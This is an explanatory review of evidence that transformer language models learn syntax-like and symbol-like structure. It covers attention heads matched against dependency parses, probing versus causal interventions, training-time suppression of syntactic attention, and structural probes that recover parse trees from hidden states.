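# Evidence that transformers learn syntax-like and symbol-like structure, and its limits

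## What syntax and symbols would mean inside a transformer

A transformer is a type of neural network that researchers at Google published in 2017 for machine translation, and that now underlies nearly all large language models. It learns by predicting text, without being given a grammar or a list of parts of speech, and its internal states are lists of numbers rather than words or formulas. Researchers have nevertheless found components in trained transformers whose activity follows grammatical relations, and others that respond to recognisable concepts or tie a word to its role in a sentence. How significant these findings are depends on what "syntax" and "symbol" mean, and on the kind of evidence behind each claim.

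### One sentence through a transformer

Given the sentence "The dog that barked chased cats", a transformer first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. In this example, each of the six words is assumed to be one token. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the original design has no other way to represent word order. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) used vectors of 512 numbers each.

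Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it.

A layer has two parts, and only one of them, attention, moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. For token i, the head scores each token j by the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

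sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The attention weights for token i are positive and sum to 1. The head computes the weighted sum of the values, rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, and another learned matrix maps rᵢ back into the residual stream of token i.

Suppose that at "chased" a head produces a score of 3 for "dog", 1 each for "barked" and "chased", and 0 each for "The" and "that". The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 2.7, 2.7, 1 and 1, so the weight on "dog" is 20.1 divided by their sum, 27.5, or about 0.73. The head therefore adds mostly a transformed copy of the vector at "dog" to the vector at "chased". A layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original design, and each adds its result independently.

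The feed-forward part, or MLP, processes each token's vector x separately. It computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. Each column of W₁ belongs to one neuron, whose activation is zero or positive. The matching row of W₂ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The original transformer had 2,048 neurons in each layer's MLP, four for each number in a token's vector.

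After the last layer, one more matrix converts the token's vector into a score for every item in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts all the matrices to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers. It can predict only from the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a transformer with layers, information from earlier tokens can reach the prediction only through attention.

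This account fits GPT-style models, in which a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. These models set the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a weight of zero. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) dropped this restriction in *BERT*. They also changed the training task, because a model that sees both sides of every word could trivially read off the word it has to predict. They picked 15 per cent of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with a blank marker, and trained the model to restore all the chosen tokens from the surrounding text. The smaller of their two models has 12 layers of 12 heads each and a residual stream of 768 numbers.

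The direction of attention affects where researchers can look for grammatical links. In BERT, each word can attend to words on both sides, so the vector at "dog" may hold information about a later "chased", and a head may link the two words from either end. In a GPT-style model, each word can attend only to itself and earlier words, so a head can link them only from "chased" back to "dog". At "dog", the model can at most predict which verb the noun will go with.

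### A dependency tree

Vaswani and colleagues inspected some attention patterns and remarked that many heads appeared to behave in ways related to the syntactic and semantic structure of sentences. Testing this requires an independent description of that structure. Much of the research takes one from dependency grammar, which describes a sentence as a set of labelled links, each from a governing word to a word that depends on it. (Linguists call the governing word the "head", a term unrelated to attention heads.) In Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, the *acl:relcl* guidelines attach the verb of a relative clause such as "that barked" to the noun the clause modifies, and give "that" a role inside the clause. The example sentence then has the following structure.

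| Word | Depends on | Relation | Links from the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| chased | nothing | root | 0 |
| dog | chased | subject | 1 |
| cats | chased | object | 1 |
| The | dog | determiner | 2 |
| barked | dog | relative clause | 2 |
| that | barked | subject | 3 |

The sentence is useful because the distance between two words in the word order can differ from their distance in the tree. "Barked" and "chased" are adjacent, but the path between them in the tree has two links and goes through "dog". "Dog" and "chased" are three positions apart but directly linked in the tree. A mechanism that only paired neighbouring words would get this sentence wrong.

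The tree is also just one possible convention. Universal Dependencies has a second, "enhanced" layer in which "dog" is the subject of "barked", and "that" refers back to "dog". This is arguably closer to the meaning, since the dog did the barking. But "dog" and "barked" now depend on each other, so the structure is no longer a tree.

### What a symbol system has

A network could track dependency relations without containing symbols in the fairly strict sense that matters to the debate about neural networks and thought. The usual source for that sense is Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 article in the journal *Cognition*, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which defines a "classical" system by two claims. The first is that some representations are atomic and others have parts that are also representations, and that the content of a complex representation depends on the contents of its parts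 and their arrangement. The second is that processes apply to a representation by virtue of its form. In their example, a rule that takes anything of the form P&Q and yields P turns A&B into A and (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F) into A∨B∨C.

In such a notation, the main clause of the example might be written chase(dog, cats). The symbol for "dog" is a discrete part that can reappear unchanged in chase(cats, dog). The two slots, chaser and chased, are roles, which exist independently of their fillers. P and Q in the rule above are variables, which can stand for any filler. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give an example with three roles. A symbolic system represents "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as I(a, b, c) and can derive "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" by replacing a with a variable. This step depends on the form of the expression and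 would work equally well for other names, such as Dan and Ed.

Fodor and Pylyshyn add two warnings that are relevant to later findings about transformers. The first is that labeling a node does not give it internal structure. If a node labeled "A&B" excites another labeled "A", the network seems to draw the same inference as the rule. But the theorist supplied the labels, and no part of the A&B node means A. Swapping the labels would not change the network's transitions. The second warning is that spreading a node over many units does not by itself give it constituents. A pattern across 768 numbers has parts, but they are constituents only if they represent something themselves.

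Their definition also requires the structure of a system's expressions to cause its behavior, so a system that merely contains structured expressions does not qualify. A transformer takes in and produces discrete tokens, but in between it computes with vectors. To meet the definition, those vectors would have to contain something that functions as constituents and roles, and later layers would have to use it. One proposal for how vectors could do this is to represent each pairing of a role and its filler as a tensor product of their vectors.

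Systematicity is the property that symbol systems of this kind are supposed to explain. A capacity is systematic if the ability to handle one combination of parts brings with it the ability to handle related ones. For example, anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from a phrase book, where someone could memorise one entry without knowing the next. Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that systematicity is more than a claim about behaviour. A system that stored both sentences in a list would get both right, but the list wouldn't explain why the system never has one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity to make a general argument against neural networks as models of thought. Systematicity would lead us to expect correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts, which researchers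 call compositional generalisation, but that is a separate thing to measure.

### Behaviour, decoding and intervention

Evidence about syntax in a transformer comes in three kinds. Behavioural evidence uses only inputs and outputs. A common form is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ at one point, only one of which is grammatical. In the present tense, the running example gives "The dog that barked chases cats" and "The dog that barked chase cats". A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, but passing does not show how it did so. "Dog" is the only noun before the verb, so a model that matched verbs to the most recent noun would also pass. Preferring "chases" to "chase" in "The dog that feared the cats chases birds" would rule out that shortcut, though not every other. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding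 AI from the Inside*, that results on a finite test set do not guarantee any particular mechanism.

Decoding examines a model's internal vectors. A researcher collects the vectors for many words whose grammatical role is already known and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the role from the vector. The simplest probe is ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector, W and b are learned, and g turns the raw scores into a prediction. If the probe does well on words outside its training set, the role is recoverable from the vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, which researchers have applied to a wide variety of models and linguistic properties.

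An intervention changes the activations while the model runs, to test whether the output changes as predicted. One method erases a direction w found by a probe, replacing the activation vector h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which removes only the component of h along w. Another, activation patching, copies activations from a run on "The dogs that barked" into a run on "The dog that barked" and tests whether the model now gives "chase" a higher probability than "chases". A third blocks a single attention link. These experiments give evidence about what the model uses, which a probe alone does not.

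A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. At any depth, the residual stream holds leftovers from earlier processing along with whatever later layers will read, and a probe cannot tell the two apart. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows with synthetic data that models encoded a property even when it was random noise with no bearing on their task. Probes also learn from labelled examples, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the possibility that a powerful probe picks up the grammar from those labels and surface cues, with little help from the model. The usual check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones. A small difference means that the probe's accuracy may come from its own training rather than from structure in the model.

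Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether models use the structure that probes can decode from them, on a task where the correct analysis is beyond dispute. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), with 20 or more types of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one still open. Probes could recover the nesting depth at each point and the distance between two brackets in the tree. Yet in harder versions of the task, erasing the depth direction did not lower accuracy, although the probe's estimates correlated with true depth at about 0.67. Erasing a few distance directions also had almost no effect, while erasing the same number of random directions did substantial damage. The models relied instead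 on the attention link from the closing bracket to its partner. Blocking it lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 for a random link.

The same design gave a similar result on simple English. Sharma and colleagues trained a model to make a verb agree with its subject when up to three distracting phrases separated them, which it did more than 99 per cent of the time. Blocking the one link between subject and verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

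In the bracket task, however, interventions on the queries and keys showed that the depth and distance directions help determine where the second layer attends. It is therefore safer to conclude that these directions are not needed in the residual stream than that they are unused. The evidence is also limited because the models are tiny and both tasks require finding a single matching token, which favours a mechanism with one decisive link.

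The gap persists in larger models, but its size varies. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the relation between a concept and the broader one above it was linearly decodable in all four language models studied. The decoded directions had a good deal of influence on the words that two Llama models predicted, but often had little in Qwen3 14B. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe for whether a statement is true into features, which are directions in activation space that each represent some property. The features closest to the probe's direction were poor predictors of what drove the model's answers. Features chosen by how active they were, as well as by how close they were to the probe's direction, flipped the answers nearly three times as often, but still in only 17.6 per cent of cases.

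A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. Probes recovered hardly any count information from certain middle-layer tokens, yet patching those tokens changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes easily recovered counts from tokens that no longer affected the answer.

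Interventions also have weaknesses. Erasing one property may damage others that share its directions, so a drop in accuracy has more than one possible explanation. Patching shows that a token matters but not what information it carries, so probes are still useful alongside it. When an erasure changes nothing, the model may still have been using the information, because a redundant copy or another pathway can preserve the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues caution.

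## Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

### Scoring one head against a parse

An attention head is the easiest part of a transformer to compare with a dependency parse, because both link pairs of words. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each head as a parser that needs no training. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction, and they counted how often the parse contained that link. They did this separately for each grammatical relation, both from the dependent to its governing word and in reverse. In the earlier example, the head gives the link from "chased" to "dog" a weight of 0.73, so it correctly predicts the subject. A weight of 0.3 would count equally if no other word received more.

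A high score is weak evidence that a head is sensitive to grammar if the two words are usually adjacent. English determiners often come right before their nouns, so a head that always attended to the next word would score well on determiners. The usual control is a fixed-offset baseline, which always predicts the most common distance between the two words in a given relation.

In "The dog that barked chased cats", the subject of "barked" is "that", one word back, and the subject of "chased" is "dog", three words back. A rule that always picks the previous word would wrongly choose "barked" as the subject of "chased", and a rule that always goes three words back would wrongly choose "The" as the subject of "barked". A head that gets both subjects right can't be relying on distance alone. It could still be relying on something cruder than the subject relation, since parts of speech already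 narrow the choice a good deal.

Clark and colleagues scored the 144 heads of the smaller BERT model on the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus of Wall Street Journal text. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, scored the 384 heads of the larger model, ignoring the direction of each link. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models whose encoder (the half that reads the source sentence) has 48 heads. Voita's team used an automatic parser to label the sentences, so some of the apparent errors may be the parser's. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the best head, then the accuracy of the best fixed offset, in per cent. The translation figures are for a model trained on 2.5 million English–Russian sentence pairs.

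| Relation | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT | Translation encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 86.8 / 40.0 | 86.4 / 40.5 | 78 / 41 |
| Determiner | 94.3 / 51.7 | 96.3 / 56.7 | not scored |
| Subject | 58.5 / 45.5 | 60.7 / 40.4 | 52 / 35 |
| Adjective of a noun | 75.6 / 68.3 | 84.0 / 78.7 | 82 / 72 |
| Adverbial modifier | 48.8 / 40.2 | 62.6 / 57.6 | 52 / 46 |

The head's score and the positional rule's score together put a lower bound on the head's accuracy where the rule fails. In the smaller BERT, the best offset finds 40 per cent of objects. Even if the object head gets all of those right, it must also find 46.8 of the remaining 60, or 78 per cent. For subjects, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 13 of 54.5, or 24 per cent. The true figure may be much higher, but an average over newspaper text doesn't establish that the subject head would link "chased" to "dog". For adjectives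 and adverbs, position explains most of the score.

Picking the best of several hundred heads could produce a high score by luck. Htut and colleagues checked this with a BERT of the same size and random weights, whose best heads found 12.9 per cent of objects and 16.8 per cent of subjects, so the alignment comes from training. But this alignment is a poor measure of a model's overall ability. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training that does better on many language tasks, reached only 69.3 per cent on objects and 50.2 per cent on subjects.

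Some heads follow a grammatical relation across several words. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) reproduces a BERT example in which "its" attends sharply to "plant", the noun it modifies, across five other tokens. In a phrase like "the dog's tail", the same possessive head marks 's as the dependent of "tail", whereas the treebank's convention is to mark "dog". Clark and colleagues counted the head's output as correct.

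The demands of the training text also seem to affect which relations a model's heads follow. When Voita and colleagues trained on film subtitles instead, the best head's accuracy at finding a verb's subject rose from 45 to 77 per cent, while the offset baseline rose only from 35 to 45. They suggest this is because subtitles vary more between subjects such as "I", "you" and "she", which makes the subject more important for choosing a verb form in the translation.

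### From single links to whole trees

If each word is linked to the word on which it has the largest weight, the links may not form a tree. Suppose that "that" has its largest weight, 0.6, on "barked", while "barked" has its largest, 0.5, on "that". The two words are then linked only to each other, and nothing connects them to the rest of the sentence. A maximum spanning tree algorithm instead finds the tree whose links have the highest total weight. It starts from each word's strongest link to a possible governing word and breaks any loops in the way that loses the least total weight. Suppose "barked" also has a weight of 0.4 on "dog", and "that" has 0.2 on "dog". Keeping the link from "that" to "barked" and attaching "barked" to "dog" gives a total of 1.0, while keeping the link from "barked" to "that" and attaching "that" to "dog" gives 0.7. The algorithm chooses the first option, which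 matches the parse.

Researchers then count the share of links that also appear in the parse, often ignoring their direction. A trivial baseline links each word to the next. In the running example, this baseline gets three of the five links right ("The" with "dog", "that" with "barked", "chased" with "cats"), even though the sentence has a relative clause in the middle.

In English, single heads barely outperform a simple chain that links each word to its neighbour. Htut and colleagues extracted a tree from every head and supplied the correct root, but the best trees were not much better than the chain. Clark and colleagues didn't require a tree, and their best head found the governing word for only 34.5 per cent of words, compared with 26.3 per cent for a rule that always picks the next word. Both groups concluded that BERT has heads that specialise in one relation but no head that parses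 whole sentences.

The information might still be there, spread over many heads. To test this, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights of all heads at once. It estimates the probability that word i governs word j as

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ (wₖ aᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ aᵏⱼᵢ) )

where aᵏᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j in head k, and wₖ and uₖ are learned. According to a survey, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, this version attached 61 per cent of words correctly. Letting the learned weights depend on the two words raised the figure to 77 per cent. Some of that gain may reflect the probe's own training, but the same probe did substantially worse on a BERT whose weights were random apart from its embeddings, so the trained attention weights contribute a good deal.

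English is a favourable test case because its word order is rigid. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, extracted trees from a multilingual BERT in 18 languages, using about 1,000 parallel sentences in each. They first multiplied each attention weight by the weight in the opposite direction, so that a link scored highly only if the two words attended to each other. The best head beat the chain baseline in every language, but the margins varied widely: 47 per cent against 36 in English, 53 against 40 in Czech, and 41 against 40 in French.

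Their result for subjects is better evidence than any of the whole trees. A single head, the ninth in layer 3, found 60 per cent of subject links in English and 52 per cent in Hindi. Guessing the word at the best fixed distance found 39 per cent in English but only 10 per cent in Hindi, where the object and its modifiers often stand between subject and verb. A head that had learned only a typical English distance would therefore do poorly in Hindi.

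### Heads in GPT-style models

Attention in a GPT-style model runs only backwards, so each link has just one possible direction. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied the smallest GPT-2 on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. Instead of counting only the largest weights, they measured the share of a head's total attention that connects grammatically related words:

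alignment = Σ aᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is 1 if an automatic parser links the two words and 0 otherwise. The analysis excludes the first token of each sentence, which receives 57 per cent of all attention, apparently because heads attend to it by default when no other token is relevant.

Attention aligned most closely with grammatical relations in the middle layers, but the highest-scoring head had little to do with grammar. It scored 0.42 by attending to the previous token almost regardless of what the words were. Adjacent tokens in the corpus have a 42 per cent chance of being grammatically related, so always attending to the previous token would give the same score.

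Aoyama and Wilcox (*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, 2025) applied the largest-weight method to small GPT-2 models and to Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. They found that heads matching grammatical relations emerge in these models too. The largest model they tested has 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

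Researchers studying larger models have mostly changed the heads and measured the output, which gives more evidence about the heads' effects than about how well they match a parse. In *Separating Syntax from Language*, Sonkin and Baeumel (2026) studied how translation prompts determine word order. In one example, Llama 3 8B was about to translate "the green car" into French, which puts the noun first (*voiture verte*). Into this run they copied activations from another, in which the model was about to translate "the red chair" into Dutch, which puts the adjective first. Copying from layer 14 made *verte* the most likely next word, so the model had switched to Dutch word order while still producing French. Copying from layer 17 gave the Dutch word for green, and copying from layer 19 gave the Dutch word for red.

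Sonkin and Baeumel traced much of the word-order effect to a single head in each of Llama 3 and Aya Expanse. In mGPT, the effect was spread over several heads. The effects were modest. Averaged over language pairs, copying a whole layer raised the probability of the reordered word by at most 0.10 in the two larger models and 0.02 in mGPT. Choosing between noun-first and adjective-first order is also a coarser task than linking a particular verb to its subject.

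Two other studies strengthened heads instead of replacing their activations. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports heads that attend to linguistically related tokens in four open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some of these heads served several relations, and increasing their attention to the related tokens improved performance. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying three heads in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters improved or maintained accuracy on sentences like "What did the dog chase?", where the object of the verb comes first.

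Attention heads do only part of the syntactic processing in a transformer. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to transform the syntax of sentences while researchers switched off each head and each MLP in turn. The MLPs accounted for 65 per cent of the total effect and attention for 35 per cent. Comparing attention weights with parses does not measure the MLPs' contribution.

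### Whether attention weights explain the output

A word's attention weight can differ greatly from how much the word contributes to the head's output, because the contribution also depends on the length of the value vector that the weight multiplies. In the earlier example, "dog" has a weight of 0.73 and "barked" has a weight of 0.10. If the value vector at "dog" has length 0.1 and the one at "barked" has length 2, "dog" contributes a vector of length 0.07 and "barked" contributes one of length 0.2. The value vector at "dog" may also carry information about other words, which earlier layers moved to that position.

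In BERT, over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to a marker that separates passages of text. Clark and colleagues calculated how sensitive the model's loss was to each attention weight and found that, from layer 5 on, changing the attention to this marker had very little effect on the loss. They suggest that a head attends to the marker when its function doesn't apply to the current word. For instance, in the head that links objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the marker.

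Ravishankar and colleagues summarise a broader dispute over such weights that began in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not faithfully explain a model's predictions. The weights correlated poorly with standard measures of how much each input word matters, and very different weights could leave the prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that one cannot detach attention weights from the network that produced them and swap in others. The alternative weights they examined, which were found through training, performed poorly compared with ordinary attention. They accepted that attention doesn't give the only faithful explanation, but held that it can give a plausible one.

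An experiment by Ravishankar and colleagues supports the point about detachment. They trained their multilingual BERT further as a parser, which raised the best head's score on English trees from 47 to 71 per cent. They extracted these trees from the treebanks used in the training, so the result shows what attention can store, not how well it generalises. Updating only the value matrices raised the score to 64 per cent, compared with 53 for the keys alone and 66 for the queries alone, even though the queries and keys determine the attention weights. Presumably the new values changed the inputs to later layers, and so changed those layers' attention.

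For syntax, this leaves a head's match with a parse as a reason to test the head, and no more than that. Voita and colleagues tested theirs by pruning. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

L = L_translation + λ Σₕ P(gateₕ ≠ 0)

A larger λ closes more gates, and in practice each gate ended up almost fully open or closed. The English–Russian model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after 38 of its 48 encoder heads were removed. The subtitle model lost 0.25 points with four encoder heads left. Pruning removed the heads with clear positional or syntactic functions last. Limisiewicz and Mareček report that the share of syntactic heads rose from 17 to 40 per cent when three quarters of the heads were removed.

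Most heads in a trained translation model are thus dispensable, though syntactic heads are less so. But the encoder kept learning during pruning, and heads that had followed position began to follow grammatical relations as well, so a surviving head may have taken over the function of a pruned one. Several heads also followed the same relation from the start, so when one is pruned, the others can compensate. The extra heads are also useful during training. When Voita and colleagues pruned all types of attention, their sparsest English–Russian model scored 28.90 BLEU, while a model trained from scratch with the same few heads scored 28.41.

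### Encouraging and suppressing syntactic attention during training

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, point out that experiments on a finished network cannot show whether it needed a structure in order to learn. A syntactic head could be a by-product of training, or a leftover from an early stage that the rest of the network has adapted to. They therefore trained BERT models from three random starting points and tested them during training. They measured syntactic attention by taking the best head for each relation, as Clark and colleagues had done, and calculating the share of words linked to the right governing word. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs on which guessing gives 50 per cent.

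Syntactic attention appeared abruptly, at about the same point in every run, as the model's loss on masked words began to fall steeply. Syntactic attention then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply. The whole drop in the loss took 20,000 to 30,000 training steps. This order would make sense if the grammatical ability that BLiMP tests depended on the heads, but both could also depend on something else the model was learning at the time.

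To separate these possibilities, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

L = L_masked + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ∈D(i) γᵢⱼ

D(i) is the set of words that depend on word i, according to an automatic parser, and γᵢⱼ is the largest attention weight between words i and j. A positive λ penalises attention between related words, and a negative λ rewards it. In the running example, a positive λ would discourage attention between "chased" and "dog" but not between "chased" and "barked". The table gives the results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and each model was trained further on these tasks.

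| Syntactic attention | Loss on masked words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither abrupt rise clearly occurred, and the model ended up worse on all three measures. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. Their results support a weaker claim, because a BLiMP score of 0.67 is still well above chance, and they allow that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost. The penalty also discourages direct attention between related words, whatever information that attention carries, so part of the damage may have nothing to do with syntax. Penalising attention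 between unrelated words at similar distances would help to separate the syntactic damage from the rest.

Encouraging syntactic attention sped up early learning, but by 100,000 steps the model was no better on BLiMP and much worse on the other two measures. Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition between strategies. In the suppressed models, the loss also fell sharply, starting at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training, which suggests that these models had learned another way to use context. If syntactic attention keeps a model from learning that alternative, briefly delaying syntactic attention might let the model benefit from both.

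Suppression for 3,000 steps produced a slightly lower loss, and the heads then appeared sooner and more strongly, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Prolonged suppression prevented the abrupt rise in syntactic attention, even after the penalty ended. The worst models were those in which suppression ended while the alternative strategy was taking hold.

Aoyama and Wilcox found a similar sequence in GPT-style models. In Pythia, syntactic attention rose suddenly after about 512 million tokens of training, and BLiMP scores rose immediately afterward. In two-layer GPT-2 models, the same kind of penalty lowered BLiMP scores, and a stronger penalty lowered them further. With the penalty, the models' word probabilities also tended to predict more accurately how long people spend reading each word, so matching a parse more closely does not make a model more like a human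 reader.

Whether a model has syntactic attention is a better guide to its grammatical ability than how much it has. Chen and colleagues compared 25 BERT models that differed only in their random starting points and found no significant correlation between how well the attention heads matched a parse and how well the model did on BLiMP.

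## Syntax trees recovered from hidden states

The trees that researchers extracted from single attention heads were barely more accurate than a chain linking each word to the next. The vectors in the residual stream, which this literature calls hidden states, contain much more information about the tree. A simple probe recovers about four fifths of the links in a dependency parse from the hidden states of the larger BERT. It is harder to say how much this reveals about a model's knowledge of grammar, because the probe itself learns from parsed sentences, and models with higher probe scores do not clearly do better on tests of grammar.

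### Tree distance as squared distance

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the geometry of the vectors contains the whole parse tree. Their hypothesis was that words close together in the tree are also close together in space, once one sets aside the directions that carry other information. Their structural probe is a single matrix B, the same for every sentence. For words i and j with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, it predicts the number of links between them in the tree, d(i, j), as the squared length of B(hᵢ − hⱼ). The language model stays fixed while training adjusts B to minimise

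L = Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where |s| is the number of words in sentence s.

In "The dog chased cats", "dog" and "cats" depend on "chased", and "The" depends on "dog". If B turns each word's vector into three numbers, a perfect result would be chased = (0, 0, 0), dog = (1, 0, 0), The = (1, 1, 0) and cats = (0, 0, 1).

| Pair | Difference | Squared distance | Links in the tree |
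|---|---|---|---|
| The, dog | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| dog, chased | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| cats, chased | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| The, chased | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| dog, cats | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| The, cats | (1, 1, −1) | 3 | 3 |

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, proved that the same construction works for any tree. The root goes at the origin, and every other word goes one unit away from its governing word, in a direction perpendicular to all the other steps. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words joined by a path of m links is then m. An exact fit for a tree of n words needs n − 1 dimensions. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so random steps give a good approximation.

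A spanning tree algorithm then recovers the tree, as it does from attention weights, but by minimising total distance. For this sentence, it picks the three pairs at distance 1. Linking each word to the next would give the same tree, so this sentence doesn't test the probe. But in "The dog that barked chased cats", the construction puts "dog" and "chased" at a squared distance of 1, and the adjacent words "barked" and "chased" at 2.

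Ordinary distances could not match the tree for that longer sentence. "Dog" is linked to "The", "barked" and "chased", and any two of these three words are two links apart. To match the tree, "dog" would have to lie halfway between the words in each pair, which is possible for one pair but not for all three at once.

Distances alone do not show which of two linked words governs the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second matrix so that the squared length of a word's vector matches its depth, the number of links between it and the root. The deeper word in a linked pair is the dependent. In the coordinates above, "chased" has a squared length of 0, "dog" and "cats" have 1, and "The" has 2.

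They trained and tested the probes on the Penn Treebank. The table shows the percentage of links recovered, ignoring direction, and the correlation between true and predicted distances. ELMo is an earlier language model that uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer.

| Source of the tree | Links recovered | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbouring words | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
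| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The probe does worse than the chain on ELMo's word vectors, so it cannot build a parser from just any informative vectors. Adding an untrained layer that mixes in context brings the score to 59.8, mostly through simple departures from the chain. The larger BERT scores 23 points higher, though the comparison is rough because the untrained layer isn't a transformer. From layer 16 of the larger BERT, the depth probe found the root of the sentence 90 per cent of the time.

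The tree can also be captured in relatively few dimensions. The larger BERT has 1,024 numbers per vector, but letting B produce more than 64 or 128 numbers did not improve the results further. The fit is only approximate. When Coenen and colleagues measured the squared distance between directly linked words, the average ranged from about 1.2 to about 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, whereas a perfect fit would give 1 for every link.

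### Types and directions of relations

"The dog chased cats" and "Cats chased the dog" have the same distances between the same words, and the same depths. Even a perfect structural probe would therefore leave open who chased whom. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the direction from one word to the other carries the missing information. Their polar probe is also a single matrix B, but its training loss has a second term:

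L = L_distance + λ · mean[ (cos(Bs, Bs′) − same(s, s′))² ]

Here s and s′ are each the difference between the vectors of two linked words, and same(s, s′) is 1 if the two links are of the same grammatical type and 0 otherwise. The added term favors a B that makes all subject links point in one direction and all object links in a perpendicular one. In the coordinates above, the subject link points along (1, 0, 0) and the object link along (0, 0, 1). For "Cats chased the dog", "cats" would move to (1, 0, 0) and "dog" to (0, 0, 1).

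The two terms cannot both reach zero for every sentence. In "The dog that barked chased cats", the path from "chased" to "that" includes two subject links. If these point the same way, they add up to a step of length 2, and the squared distance becomes 5 instead of 3. Two adjectives modifying one noun would also be placed at the same point. Despite this conflict, the polar probe recovered about as many links as the structural probe.

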